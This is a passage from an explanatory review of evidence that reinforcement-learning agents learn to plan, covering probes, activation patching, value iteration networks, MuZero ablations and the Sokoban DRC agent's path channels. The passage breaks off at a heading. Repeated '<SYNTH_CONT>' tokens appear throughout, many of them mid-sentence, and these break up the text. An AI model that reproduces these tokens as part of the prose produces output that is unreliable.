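The problem was rare in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on units working outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent on one grammar task, but only after Liu and Chen prevented the search from using the genuine direction. Their test is unreliable when every unit stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal, so the true rates could be higher. Steering with a probe's weights is probably less prone to this problem than such a search, because training fits the weights to a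 label and not to the network's output, but steering with large multiples of them is still risky.

### The form of the plan has to be guessed first

A probe needs labels, and patching needs a pair of inputs, so both start from an idea of what the plan contains. The logit lens seems to avoid this. It feeds the activations after an intermediate layer into the network's output head, which turns activations into logits for moves or words. This is possible in a transformer because every layer adds to the same residual stream. For example, the head might favour a pawn capture after layer 8 and a king move after layer 12. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that the lens only reads the internal state, whereas patching intervenes on it. A change of preferred move could come from look-ahead or from late heuristics outweighing early ones. The lens also assumes that middle layers use the same format as the last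 one, and it has no separate output for the move after next.

An experiment reported on an online forum ran into this problem of format with the Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells in which fixed rules determine each generation from the one before. The experimenters trained a recurrent network to predict how many cells would be alive two, three or four generations later. They also trained a decoder to rebuild the starting grid from the network's encoding of it, and applied it to the network's later hidden states. The decoded grids resembled the real later generations, with average correlations between 0.73 and 0.93 depending on the set-up. The network was predicting rather than planning, but the result showed that the method could reveal intermediate states. The experimenters had made this easier by also training the network to count the cells in the first grid, which encouraged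 it to store early and late grids in the same way.

The method was then tried on a ready-made AlphaZero-style chess network. The decoder learned to rebuild the current board from an early layer, and the board after the chosen move from the last layer before the policy and value outputs separate. If the network represented future positions as complete boards, the decoder should have produced legal continuations from the layers in between. It mostly produced the current position with pieces added or missing. Some layers gave legal queen moves, but not consistently.

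This result is compatible with a network that never looks ahead. It is equally compatible with one that records "rook to h4" but leaves out the other pieces, or, as the experimenters suggested, one that plans in broader terms, such as an attack on the king's side. The null result is evidence only against the network storing complete future boards in a format this decoder could read. Jenner and colleagues guessed instead that another chess network stores information about a move on the squares involved, and they reported positive results.

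### Combining the methods

No single method can establish that a network acts on a plan. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes strong evidence for a mechanism as a combination of results in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. For plans, the evidence is most persuasive when a probe reads a future action and editing that information changes the behaviour in the predicted direction.

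The first grid in the previous section shows why the direction matters. Suppose a probe predicts from the agent's activations that the agent will take the short route along the bottom. Researchers then add the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at the squares on that route. If the agent stops or wanders, the edit may just have damaged the network, but random damage would seldom make the agent reach the goal by the long route. Bush and colleagues counted an intervention in Sokoban as successful only if the agent solved the level by the longer route they had chosen, and they compared the results with those from random vectors of about the same magnitude.

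## Agents with a built-in planner, and an agent without one that keeps up

Much of the early evidence for learned planning came from behavioural measures of how many puzzles an agent solves, how much practice it needs, and whether extra computation helps. Some agents certainly plan, because their designers gave them a planner. Comparing them with an agent without a built-in planner shows how much can be learned from behaviour alone.

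### Value iteration as layers of a network

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, turned a classic planning algorithm into part of a neural network. Value iteration calculates how good it is to be on each square of a map. It repeats two steps, which together make up the Bellman update:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

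Here s is a square, a is an action, and R is the immediate reward. P is the probability that the action leads to square s′, and V(s′) is that square's value from the previous round. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The blocked grid from the earlier example shows how this produces a route.

```
. . . . .
. # # # .
A . . # G
```

Suppose the goal has a value of 1 and γ is 0.9. After one round, the square above the goal has a value of 0.9. After the next round, the square above that has a value of 0.81, and so on around the top. The agent is 8 moves from the goal, so moving up is worth 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Moving right is worth only 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, because the agent would have to come back, so it moves up.

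Both steps correspond to standard operations in image-processing networks. A convolution computes a new number for every square from the 3-by-3 patch around it, using the same weights across the whole map. With a weight of 0.9 on the square above and 0 on the other eight, it calculates the discounted value of moving up from every square at once. The network has one set of weights for each action, and adding the rewards gives Q. The network then takes the largest Q-value at each square and feeds the result back into the same convolution. Every pass carries information one square further from the goal, so Tamar and colleagues made the number of passes proportional to the map's size.

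The designers fixed only this loop. Training sets the rewards, the weights that represent the effects of actions, and a final layer that turns the Q-values at the agent's position into a move. Because the weights are the same everywhere, they can't record that a wall blocks one particular move. The trained network instead gives obstacles a very negative reward, so routes through them score badly.

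Tamar and colleagues trained the network to imitate shortest routes and tested it on new maps. For comparison, they trained two networks without a planner: an ordinary convolutional network and one designed to label every pixel of an image.

| Map size | Value iteration network: goal reached (%) | Convolutional network (%) | Pixel-labelling network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
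| 16 × 16 | 99.3 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| 28 × 28 | 97.0 | 74.2 | 76.6 |

On the largest maps, the pixel-labelling network predicted individual moves slightly better than the network with a built-in planner (a loss of 0.09 against 0.11), but it reached the goal far less often. Accuracy on single moves is therefore a poor sign of planning. The success rate over whole routes on large, unfamiliar maps distinguishes the networks better, although those without a planner still succeeded on about three in four of these maps.

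### Leaving more of the planner to training

Later designs fix less of the algorithm, or different parts of it. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière et al., 2017) introduces I2A, an agent that simulates a few steps ahead and passes the simulations to its policy network. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber et al., 2018) puts a Monte Carlo tree search inside a network. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that is not given the rules and has to learn how the game works. *Thinker* (2023) gives an agent a learned model in which it can try out actions before each real one.

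| Design | What the designers fixed | What training sets |
|---|---|---|
| I2A | One simulated run for each possible first action, of fixed length | The model of the environment, the later actions in each run, and the network that interprets the runs |
| MCTSnet | The order of steps in a tree search, and a correct transition model | Which branches to follow, how to evaluate positions, and how to pass results back up the tree |
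| MuZero | The tree search | The transition model, the value estimates and the move probabilities |
| Thinker | The number of steps per real move | The model, and which actions to try in it |

Training requires the hidden states of MuZero's model only to predict rewards, values and moves. The model does not have to reproduce the board or the screen, so researchers cannot directly view the positions reached in its search.

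Designers know where a built-in planner is, so they can alter it and see what changes. Weber and colleagues replaced I2A's model with one that returned the current image unchanged. The agent kept the same architecture and amount of computation but did far worse at Sokoban. When it looked 5 steps ahead with a working model, it solved 85 percent of levels, compared with less than 60 percent for a standard model-free agent and 70 percent for a larger one. Looking 15 steps ahead raised this to more than 90 percent. Solving a level took about 50 moves, so it was useful to look even part of the way ahead. *Thinker* reports a similar test of an agent trained with 20 steps per move, which did worse than an ordinary agent when given only 1 step but better when given 2.

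### How much a planner matters at decision time

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) removed MuZero's search from one use at a time. The search normally supplies targets for training the policy network, chooses the actions MuZero learns from, and chooses its actions in the final test. They tested the resulting agents on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board, video games and simulated robots. Scores in the table are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

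| Where MuZero uses deep search | Median of eight tasks | Sokoban | 9 × 9 Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training targets only | 68.5 | 69.4 | 48.8 |
| Actions during training only | 66.7 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 | 88.1 | 55.5 |
| Both, and actions in the test | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A version that looked one step ahead for its training targets and used no other search had a median score of 46.7, so most of the benefit of search came during training. Switching search off in the final test reduced the share of Sokoban levels solved from 97 to 85 percent. The loss was much larger in Go, where wins against a strong amateur program fell from 72 to 40 percent, and in a task of swinging up and balancing a double pendulum.

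Even when Hamrick and colleagues limited the search to two steps during training, the policy network played Sokoban and Go reasonably well on its own. They suggest that many popular test environments, perhaps including Sokoban, demand less sophisticated reasoning than people assume.

Either good heuristics or an internal search could explain the 85 percent, as with AlphaZero's policy network, which also learned from a search. MuZero's policy network played Atari games well without search, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that it had learned to "internalise the benefits of search", which fits both explanations.

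### Sokoban without a planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), a year before Hamrick and colleagues' study, Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a Sokoban agent that had no search to learn from. They defined planning by behaviour, unlike Hubinger and colleagues, who defined optimization by internal mechanism. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly just because of how it works inside. They proposed that an agent that plans should handle many new situations, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when given more time to compute.

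In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right through a walled grid and must push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it.

Some mistakes look like progress. Suppose two targets lie one behind the other at the end of a narrow dead-end corridor. The agent pushes a box onto the nearer target and earns a reward. It then pushes a second box into the corridor until the two boxes touch. It can't push both boxes at once or get past them to push either one back, so the level can't be solved. It should have pushed the first box to the far target before bringing the second.

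Guez and colleagues used 10-by-10 grids with four boxes. An empty grid of this size allows about 38 million arrangements of the player and boxes inside its outer wall, and the inner walls differ from level to level, so memorising positions is impractical. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing it off, and lost 0.01 per step. Completing a level earned 10 points. With their discount factor of 0.97, those 10 points are worth about 2.2 when they are 50 steps away. Training therefore rewards an agent for giving up an easy point now if doing so lets it complete the level later.

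### The DRC architecture

Guez and colleagues called their network a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square. A ConvLSTM layer updates this memory as follows:

c_new = f · c_old + i · tanh(u)

h = o · tanh(c_new)

Here c is the memory and h is the layer's output. The layer computes the proposed new content u by applying convolutions to the encoded image of the board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. From the same information it computes the gates f, i and o, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set, respectively, how much old memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much to output. For example, if a memory entry is 0.8, f is 0.9, i is 0.5 and tanh(u) is −0.4, the new entry is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52.

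A DRC(D, N) has D layers, each with its own weights, and runs the whole stack N times, called ticks, before every action. The standard agent is DRC(3,3), which makes nine layer updates per action. The top layer feeds back into the bottom one. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, so that information can cross the board quickly.

Like a value iteration network, a DRC repeatedly applies the same local calculation to a map. But no part of its design represents rewards or the effects of actions, or picks the best of several options. Guez and colleagues trained it with ordinary model-free reinforcement learning, giving it only an image of the board and a reward.

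The levels come in three sets. The unfiltered set has 900,000 levels for training and 100,000 for testing. The medium set has only levels that a small DRC(1,1) failed to solve in ten attempts. That network lost its memory after every step, so these levels tend to defeat an agent that can only react to the current board. The hard set has 3,332 levels that a DRC(3,3) trained on the other two sets also failed to solve in ten attempts.

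### Solve rates and data efficiency

On the unfiltered test levels, DRC(3,3) did better than every network with a built-in planner.

| Network | Built-in planner | Solved after 20 million steps (%) | Solved after 1 billion steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | No | 80 | 99 |
| Deep residual network | No | 14 | 96 |
| Convolutional network | No | 25 | 92 |
| I2A, runs of 15 steps | Yes | 21 | 84 |
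| LSTM without a board layout | No | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC, a network with a tree-search structure | Yes | 1 | 57 |
| Value iteration network | Yes | 12 | 56 |

MCTSnet had reached 84 percent, but it learned by imitating an expert. The comparison is not entirely fair to the planners. Weber and colleagues had originally reported 90 percent for I2A, under somewhat different training conditions. The value iteration network is at a disadvantage in Sokoban because it plans over the squares of a map, and Sokoban requires planning over arrangements of boxes. The network is better suited to finding a way across a 32-by-32 grid. On that task it learned faster than the DRC at first, solving 80 percent of grids after a million steps, compared with 30 percent for the DRC. After ten million steps the DRC was slightly ahead, with 99 percent to the network's 97.

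The convolutional network has no memory, no repeated computation and no planner, yet it solved 92 percent of the levels and also beat I2A. A high solve rate in Sokoban is therefore not enough to show that an agent plans.

The DRC's speed of learning is more striking. It was solving 80 percent of levels at a point in training when no other network had passed 25 percent. It also needed fewer different levels. When Guez and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 levels, repeated many times, its solve rate on new levels was 6.5 percentage points below its rate on the training levels. For DRC(1,1) the gap was 33.5 points, although it has only about 15 percent fewer weights. More computation per action seems to have helped the larger network find rules that carry over to new levels, but those rules could be either a planning procedure or good heuristics.

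### Harder levels

Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) on levels with four boxes and tested it on levels with seven, where it lost only 3.5 points. DRC(1,1) lost 18.5. I2A, the agent with an explicit model of the game, lost the most, 34 points in its designers' own test. Hamrick and colleagues found something similar in a simplified Pac-Man, where search helped only a little in mazes of a new kind, even with a perfect simulator. Search depends on a value function and a policy, which must also work in the new situation. Good generalisation is therefore weaker evidence of planning than Guez and colleagues assumed.

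DRC(3,3) solved 91.5 percent of the medium levels after training on that difficulty. DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers that each run once per action, learned more slowly but reached 94 percent. It also solved 80 percent of the hard levels in less than 48 minutes of computation. A conventional tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94 percent of the hard levels but took 10 hours. DRC(1,9), which repeats one layer nine times, did worse than DRC(3,3) on the unfiltered levels. So repetition alone doesn't explain the agent's success, and a network with enough layers doesn't need repeated ticks.

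### Time to think

The last test comes closest to isolating a planning process. Guez and colleagues took networks already trained on unfiltered levels and blocked their actions for up to 10 steps at the start of a level, while the networks kept running. The board and the weights stayed the same, so the networks gained only extra computation, up to 90 layer updates for a DRC(3,3).

On 5,000 medium levels, the DRC networks improved by about 5 percent, while a simpler LSTM network without a board layout did not improve. Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC had learned a procedure that refines its strategy step by step, and that this is an essential property of a planning algorithm.

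But recurrence can improve heuristics too. Suppose the network has learned to match every box with the nearest target. If two boxes are matched with the same target, repeated updates could pass this information back and forth until one box gets a different target. The agent would then solve more levels without representing any future moves. The network's memory is also empty at the start of a level, so the extra steps might help just by giving the network time to store an accurate description of the board.

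Other cases are harder to classify. For example, a network might repeatedly set each square's number to one more than the smallest number among its neighbours, starting from zero at the targets. This simple local rule produces the distance to the nearest target around all the walls, and it is almost the same calculation as value iteration. Whether such a network has a heuristic or a planner depends on how planning is defined, and on whether the network applies the rule to boxes and pushes or only to empty squares.

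The DRC architecture can serve as part of a planner. Hamrick and colleagues used a DRC(3,1) as MuZero's transition model for Sokoban, and the resulting agent solved 97 percent of levels. But MuZero's search used that network, which was trained to predict the results of actions. Guez and colleagues' agent had neither a built-in search nor that training.

Bush and colleagues also question whether the agent plans or relies on complex heuristics, and behavioural tests can't settle this. Probing and editing the agent's memory during the thinking steps would give better evidence. If the agent uses these steps to plan, a probe should predict its coming pushes more accurately with each step, especially on levels it solves only when it has to wait, and editing the planned route should redirect the boxes. Testing this requires access to a trained agent, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own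 copy of DRC(3,3). *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later examined that copy's individual weights.

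## Whether the Sokoban agent forms and follows plans

Taufeeque and colleagues published their copy of the Sokoban agent DRC(3,3) and their code. The network is small, with 1.29 million weights. After two billion steps of training, it solved 99.3 percent of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6 percent of a set of medium-difficulty levels.

### Thinking steps and pacing

Making the agent wait for six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percent, and the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The extra time mainly prevents hasty pushes. On levels that the agent solved only with the six thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. In one such level, it moved box C first and then blocked box B from reaching its target while pushing box A towards another. With thinking steps, it started with A and solved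 the level.

The agent sometimes also gives itself extra time by walking in a circle and returning to the same square without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. A four-step circle loses 0.4 points and completing a level earns 10, so circling can be worthwhile if it sometimes prevents a push that would make the level unsolvable.

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. When they gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, about 75 percent of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced cycles that were about to begin with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then made the same moves as it would have after the cycle for at least 30 steps, the length of a typical solution. Finally, they retrained the agent with the option of standing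 still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often the agent stood still, but the total number of steps it spent in cycles, including standing still, hardly changed.

A probe that predicts future box pushes from the agent's activations links the pacing to a plan. On hard levels, its F1 score was 51 percent at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 percent at the same point in levels where the agent was not pacing. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points otherwise. The agent therefore tends to pace when the probe predicts its later pushes less well, and the predictions improve faster while it paces, though a low score also has more room to rise.

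Taufeeque and colleagues call most of the agent's pacing deliberate. Their experiments show that training favours pacing, but this could happen without the agent representing that it is waiting. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31 percent, compared with 13 percent for always answering "yes".

### Larger levels

The agent's last layers, which turn its memory into a move, accept only 10-by-10 boards. The layers before them apply the same weights at every square, so they work on a board of any size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last layers with probes that read the next move from the memory at every square, plus a simple formula that combines these readings into one move. They fitted the formula on 3,000 ordinary levels and left the rest of the network unchanged. They then tested the modified agent on a public collection of Sokoban levels.

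| Size of level | Solved | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 by 10 | 221 of 486 | 45 |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19 |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13 |

The agent solved some levels with three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels, including one that took 128 thinking steps. An agent that had stored answers for 10-by-10 boards could not have done this. But the agent's procedure has a limited range. On simple zigzag courses, it solved every size up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had. A textbook search would take longer on a longer course but would still solve it.

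### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3) and asked which representations a planner would need. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends mostly on the squares next to it, so they guessed that the agent stores its plan square by square. They defined two labels for each square:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it will not do so again.
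- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Suppose the agent stands on square 1 of a row, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 5. It will push the box three squares to the right, completing the level.

| Square | 1 (agent) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent will enter from | never | left | left | left | never |
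| Agent will push a box | never | right | right | right | never |

After the first push, both labels for square 2 change to "never", because the labels describe only what is still to come.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the labels from the agent's memory. A 1x1 probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a single square, and a 3x3 probe also reads the numbers for the eight surrounding squares. Baseline probes read the same squares of the raw board instead. The table gives macro F1 scores, calculated from the scores they report for each label. The ranges cover the agent's three layers.

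| Probe | Label | Agent's memory | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x1 | Agent approach | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| 1x1 | Box push | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| 3x3 | Agent approach | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| 3x3 | Box push | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The larger patch helps the baseline far more than it helps the probes on the agent's memory, which suggests that the agent stores most of the information about a square at that square. However, the 1x1 baseline is weak because its only input is whether the square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. The memory probes beat it, which shows that the memory at each square contains information from elsewhere on the board, but heuristics could have put that information there without planning.

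### How routes take shape

When the decoded labels are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues treat the full set of arrows as the agent's plan. They held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 additional ticks, and decoded the plan after each tick. The macro F1 score for both labels rose over the 15 ticks. This shows only that the decoded plan came closer to what the agent later did, which could also happen with a bad plan. But giving the agent extra ticks also helps it solve more levels, so the plans probably do get better.

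In levels designed to make the plans easy to see, some routes grow forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several can grow in the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to a bidirectional search, which works from both ends and joins the two halves. If each tick added one square at each end, a route of 10 squares would take 5 ticks instead of 10.

Some routes appear in the decoded plan and are later replaced. In one level, the planned route for a box first runs down a corridor, where the box would block the way to another box and its target. A few ticks later, the plan contains a longer route that avoids the corridor. In other levels, the plan at first has two boxes going to the same target, then changes the target for one of them. Bush and colleagues also added walls after the agent had begun, and in their examples the plan changed to go around them. When they removed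 a wall to open a shorter route, the plan switched to it in three of five examples and kept the longer route in the other two. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished.

The agent even forms routes on boards where it does not appear. This is hard to explain if the arrows only reflect where the agent is currently heading. On some of these boards the plan fades after many steps, which Bush and colleagues cannot explain.

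A test with corridors gives firmer evidence about how the agent uses extra time. The agent starts next to a box it can push straight onto a target at the entrance to a corridor. That push earns an immediate reward but seals off another box and target at the far end. With corridors of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any thinking steps. With corridors of 10 squares, it needed two thinking steps to reach that rate, and with corridors of 14, it needed three. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded route grows backwards from the far end, and the planned first push changes once the route reaches the entrance.

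The thinking steps might have helped only by giving the agent time to store an accurate description of the board, but that would not easily explain why the corridor's length matters. A local rule that passes a warning from square to square would explain it. The test therefore supports a process that spreads step by step, but it does not show that the agent compares routes.

### Rewriting the plan

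To test whether the agent uses these representations, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. The agent has to walk to a region that contains all the boxes and targets in one set of levels, and push one box to a target in the other. They designed 25 levels of each kind and rotated and mirrored them to get 200. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

At every step, the edit added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at the squares of the short route. It also added the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route, until the agent made that move. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with these vectors and with random vectors of similar size.

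| Layer edited | Agent's route (%) | Random vectors (%) | Box's route (%) | Random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors succeeded more often than one might expect, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can drive the agent off it. Their success rates also varied between sets of vectors, with standard deviations of up to 38 points. The best evidence is therefore the box result in the third layer, where the trained vectors succeeded in 80.6 percent of cases and the random ones almost never did. Making the added vectors much larger or smaller lowered the success rate.

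Edits can also improve the agent's play. Without thinking steps, the agent failed all 200 levels with a corridor that it must not block. Bush and colleagues then edited the network at the corridor's entrance by adding the vector for stepping into the corridor. This worked very well in the second layer, letting the agent solve levels that it otherwise solved only with thinking steps. Such an improvement is unlikely to come from damage to the network.

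Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar edit under harder conditions, on standard hard levels instead of ones built for the purpose. They used the smallest change that raises a probe's logit to a chosen value α:

g′ = g + w · max(0, α − w · g) / ‖w‖²

Here g is the list of activations, w contains the probe's weights for the desired direction, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of those weights. If g is (2, −1, 3) and w is (1, 0, 1), the logit is 5 and ‖w‖² is 2. To raise the logit to 9, the formula adds w twice, which gives (4, −1, 5). The intervention also sets the logits of the other directions to zero.

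With this edit, the box moved in the new direction in 49.3 percent of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have left the box stuck, for example against a wall it later had to move away from. Taufeeque and colleagues also used a looser measure, in which they tried all three alternative directions and counted a case as a success if any worked. This raised the figure to 82.5 percent. Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1 percent of cases.

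That seems to contradict the 98.8 percent that Bush and colleagues reported for the agent's route, but the two experiments used different edits. Bush and colleagues edited every square of the short route, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the agent or the box currently stood, leaving the rest of the old plan in place. The type of level also matters. In the levels with two walking routes, the choice of route does not depend on where the boxes go, whereas in an ordinary level the agent has to walk wherever the next push requires. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded from simple test levels that box directions take priority and that the agent's own directions matter mainly when the boxes leave the choice open. When they stopped editing, the agent usually dropped a poor plan they had imposed and worked out a better one.

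### The link to training

Bush and colleagues also examined 50 saved copies of the agent from the first 50 million steps of its training. They trained new probes for each copy and counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve with five thinking steps but not without them. Copies with higher probe scores gained more from the thinking steps, as did copies whose decoded plans improved more during those steps.

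Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation could arise without a causal link. It fits the results of the edits, though, and the claim would have been weakened if the benefit of thinking time had appeared long before the plans did. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit emerged within the first 70 million training steps. On medium levels it slowly declined after 200 million, perhaps because the agent had learned when to pace and needed less extra thinking time.

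### Sokoban and the five criteria

The agent represents its future moves, and changing that representation changes its behavior in the intended way. These are the two least demanding of the five criteria for planning, and the evidence for both is strong. The box labels also partly meet the criterion about consequences, because they describe what the agent's actions will do to the boxes.

The evidence that the agent compares alternatives is weaker. It comes mostly from examples of abandoned routes, which Bush and colleagues chose for illustration and did not count. Their definition of planning covers an agent that forms a single plan and repairs it when it runs into a problem, and the examples fit that description well. A set of heuristics that erases any route leading into a blocked corridor would produce the same examples. The repairs also do not always work. Taufeeque and colleagues describe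 a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to push two boxes onto the same target.

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for a score attached to each plan. A probe that read the whole board's activations explained at least 97.7 percent of the variation in the agent's overall estimate of future reward. That probe may have just counted the squares the agent was going to step on, since fewer remaining steps mean more reward. Probes on single squares explained less of the variation and showed no sign of a separate value for each route. The team did not find two competing plans represented at the same time either. Both results are compatible with a search that stores its scores in some other form.

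The agent's architecture also made its plans easier to find. A DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, so it was natural to guess that the agent labels individual squares, and a simple probe could find those labels. The same probes might give poor results on an agent that plans just as well but whose memory lacks this layout. Bush and colleagues leave open whether such an agent would learn to plan at all in a less regular environment.

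### Other agents

Some evidence comes from a residual network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on Sokoban. A probe that read all its layers predicted box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5 percent, close to the 86.4 percent for the DRC. The best score from a single layer was 63.9 percent, so different layers probably hold different parts of the plan. The network has no memory and computes everything afresh at each step, so, as expected, the plan did not improve from step to step. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the plan as causal, but the results they give for this network come only from probes. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a residual network.

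Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, though they describe these probing results as preliminary. The agent has the same grid-shaped memory as the Sokoban agent, so the result extends the claim to a new game but not to a new kind of network.

An agent studied at Harvard differs more from the DRC. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard recurrent network with 512 units, trained to survive in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only 9 by 11 squares at a time, and has to sleep, avoid predators, and find water and patches of food that run out. In each new landscape it first walks in widening loops around its starting point. Later it returns directly to food patches it has already found, and prefers those it visited recently and has eaten less from.

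Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict the agent's past and future positions from its hidden state. The decoders performed better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps in either direction, which the researchers interpret as a sign of planning. In a 2026 article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan describe the predictions as highly accurate, and acknowledge that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish an agent that plans its route from one that follows a simple heuristic.

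The decoding results leave much the same uncertainty. The agent's current position partly predicts its later ones, because the landscape has edges and the agent often returns to its starting point. A decoder that found only the current position could therefore beat a baseline that always assumes an average displacement. The designers also trained the agent to report its own position, and without this extra objective the decoders did no better than chance. The study reports no edits to the hidden state. It is therefore evidence that the agent tracks its current position, but much weaker evidence than the Sokoban experiments that the agent represents where it will go and acts on that.

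## How the Sokoban agent's weights build a plan

The experiments so far show that the Sokoban agent forms a plan and acts on it, but not how it builds the plan or whether its method amounts to search. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for answers in the weights of their own DRC(3,3). The agent uses the same weights on every level, so a mechanism found in them should operate on every level.

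### Path channels

Each of the agent's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. The values of one of these numbers across all squares form a map called a channel, so the network has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and sorted them by what they track.

| What the channel tracks | Channels |
|---|---|
| Box pushes in one direction | 20 |
| Agent moves in one direction | 10 |
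| Moves in several directions | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing they could identify | 21 |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are the path channels. If a box-right channel has a high value on a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. In some channels, a strongly negative value means the same thing.

Two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The agent therefore has short-term channels for roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box will leave a square to the right and another will later leave it downwards, a long-term box-down channel is active at that square well in advance, and a short-term box-down channel takes over once the first box has gone.

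To test whether these channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what had built up in them. They replaced the channels' values with those the network computes from the previous image alone, starting with an empty memory. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by only 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

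Editing the channels also changes what the agent does. In a test on 10,000 moves, edits to the box channels could make the agent take an alternative action in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for the probes from Taufeeque and colleagues' first study. Edits to the channels for the agent's own movement succeeded in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for the probes. These movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test also included moves where it was pushing one.

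### How a path grows

The encoder, which processes the image of the board, starts the paths. Its weights detect boxes, targets and the agent from a few squares away. They activate squares leading away from a box and squares leading towards a target.

Plan extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. A kernel is a small grid of convolution weights, here 3 by 3, that determines how a value in one channel affects nearby squares in the same channel or another one. In a box-right channel, a forward kernel carries a high value one square to the right, where the box will be after the push. A backward kernel carries it one square to the left, because a box pushed right from there would land on the square already on the path.

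Other kernels turn a path by carrying a value from one direction's channel to another's, for example from box-right to box-down. Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, so a path mostly turns where it can't continue straight. At walls and targets, the encoder and the channels that track fixed objects add negative values that stop the path.

Taufeeque and colleagues call this a transition model because the kernels encode how a push changes a box's position. The model is limited because the kernels extend one box's path by a square and depend on other signals to stop it, rather than predicting the whole next board. The pattern is clearest in averages over many kernels, and when Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels that extend box-down paths, most didn't show it.

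The kernels also explain why the agent failed on zigzag courses larger than 15 by 15. They are just strong enough for the paths on its 10-by-10 training boards. On larger boards the values fade after 10 to 15 squares, and further thinking doesn't restore them. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the layers' outputs by 1.2, the agent solved zigzag courses up to 25 by 25. It also solved a level with a dead end at 40 by 40. Before the change, it had solved that level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30.

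This is good evidence for the account, because the account identified a weakness that strengthening the weights largely fixed. But strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, so other channels may also help sustain long paths. With a strengthening factor of 1.4, the plan on a 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop and values elsewhere changed erratically.

### Pruning a dead end

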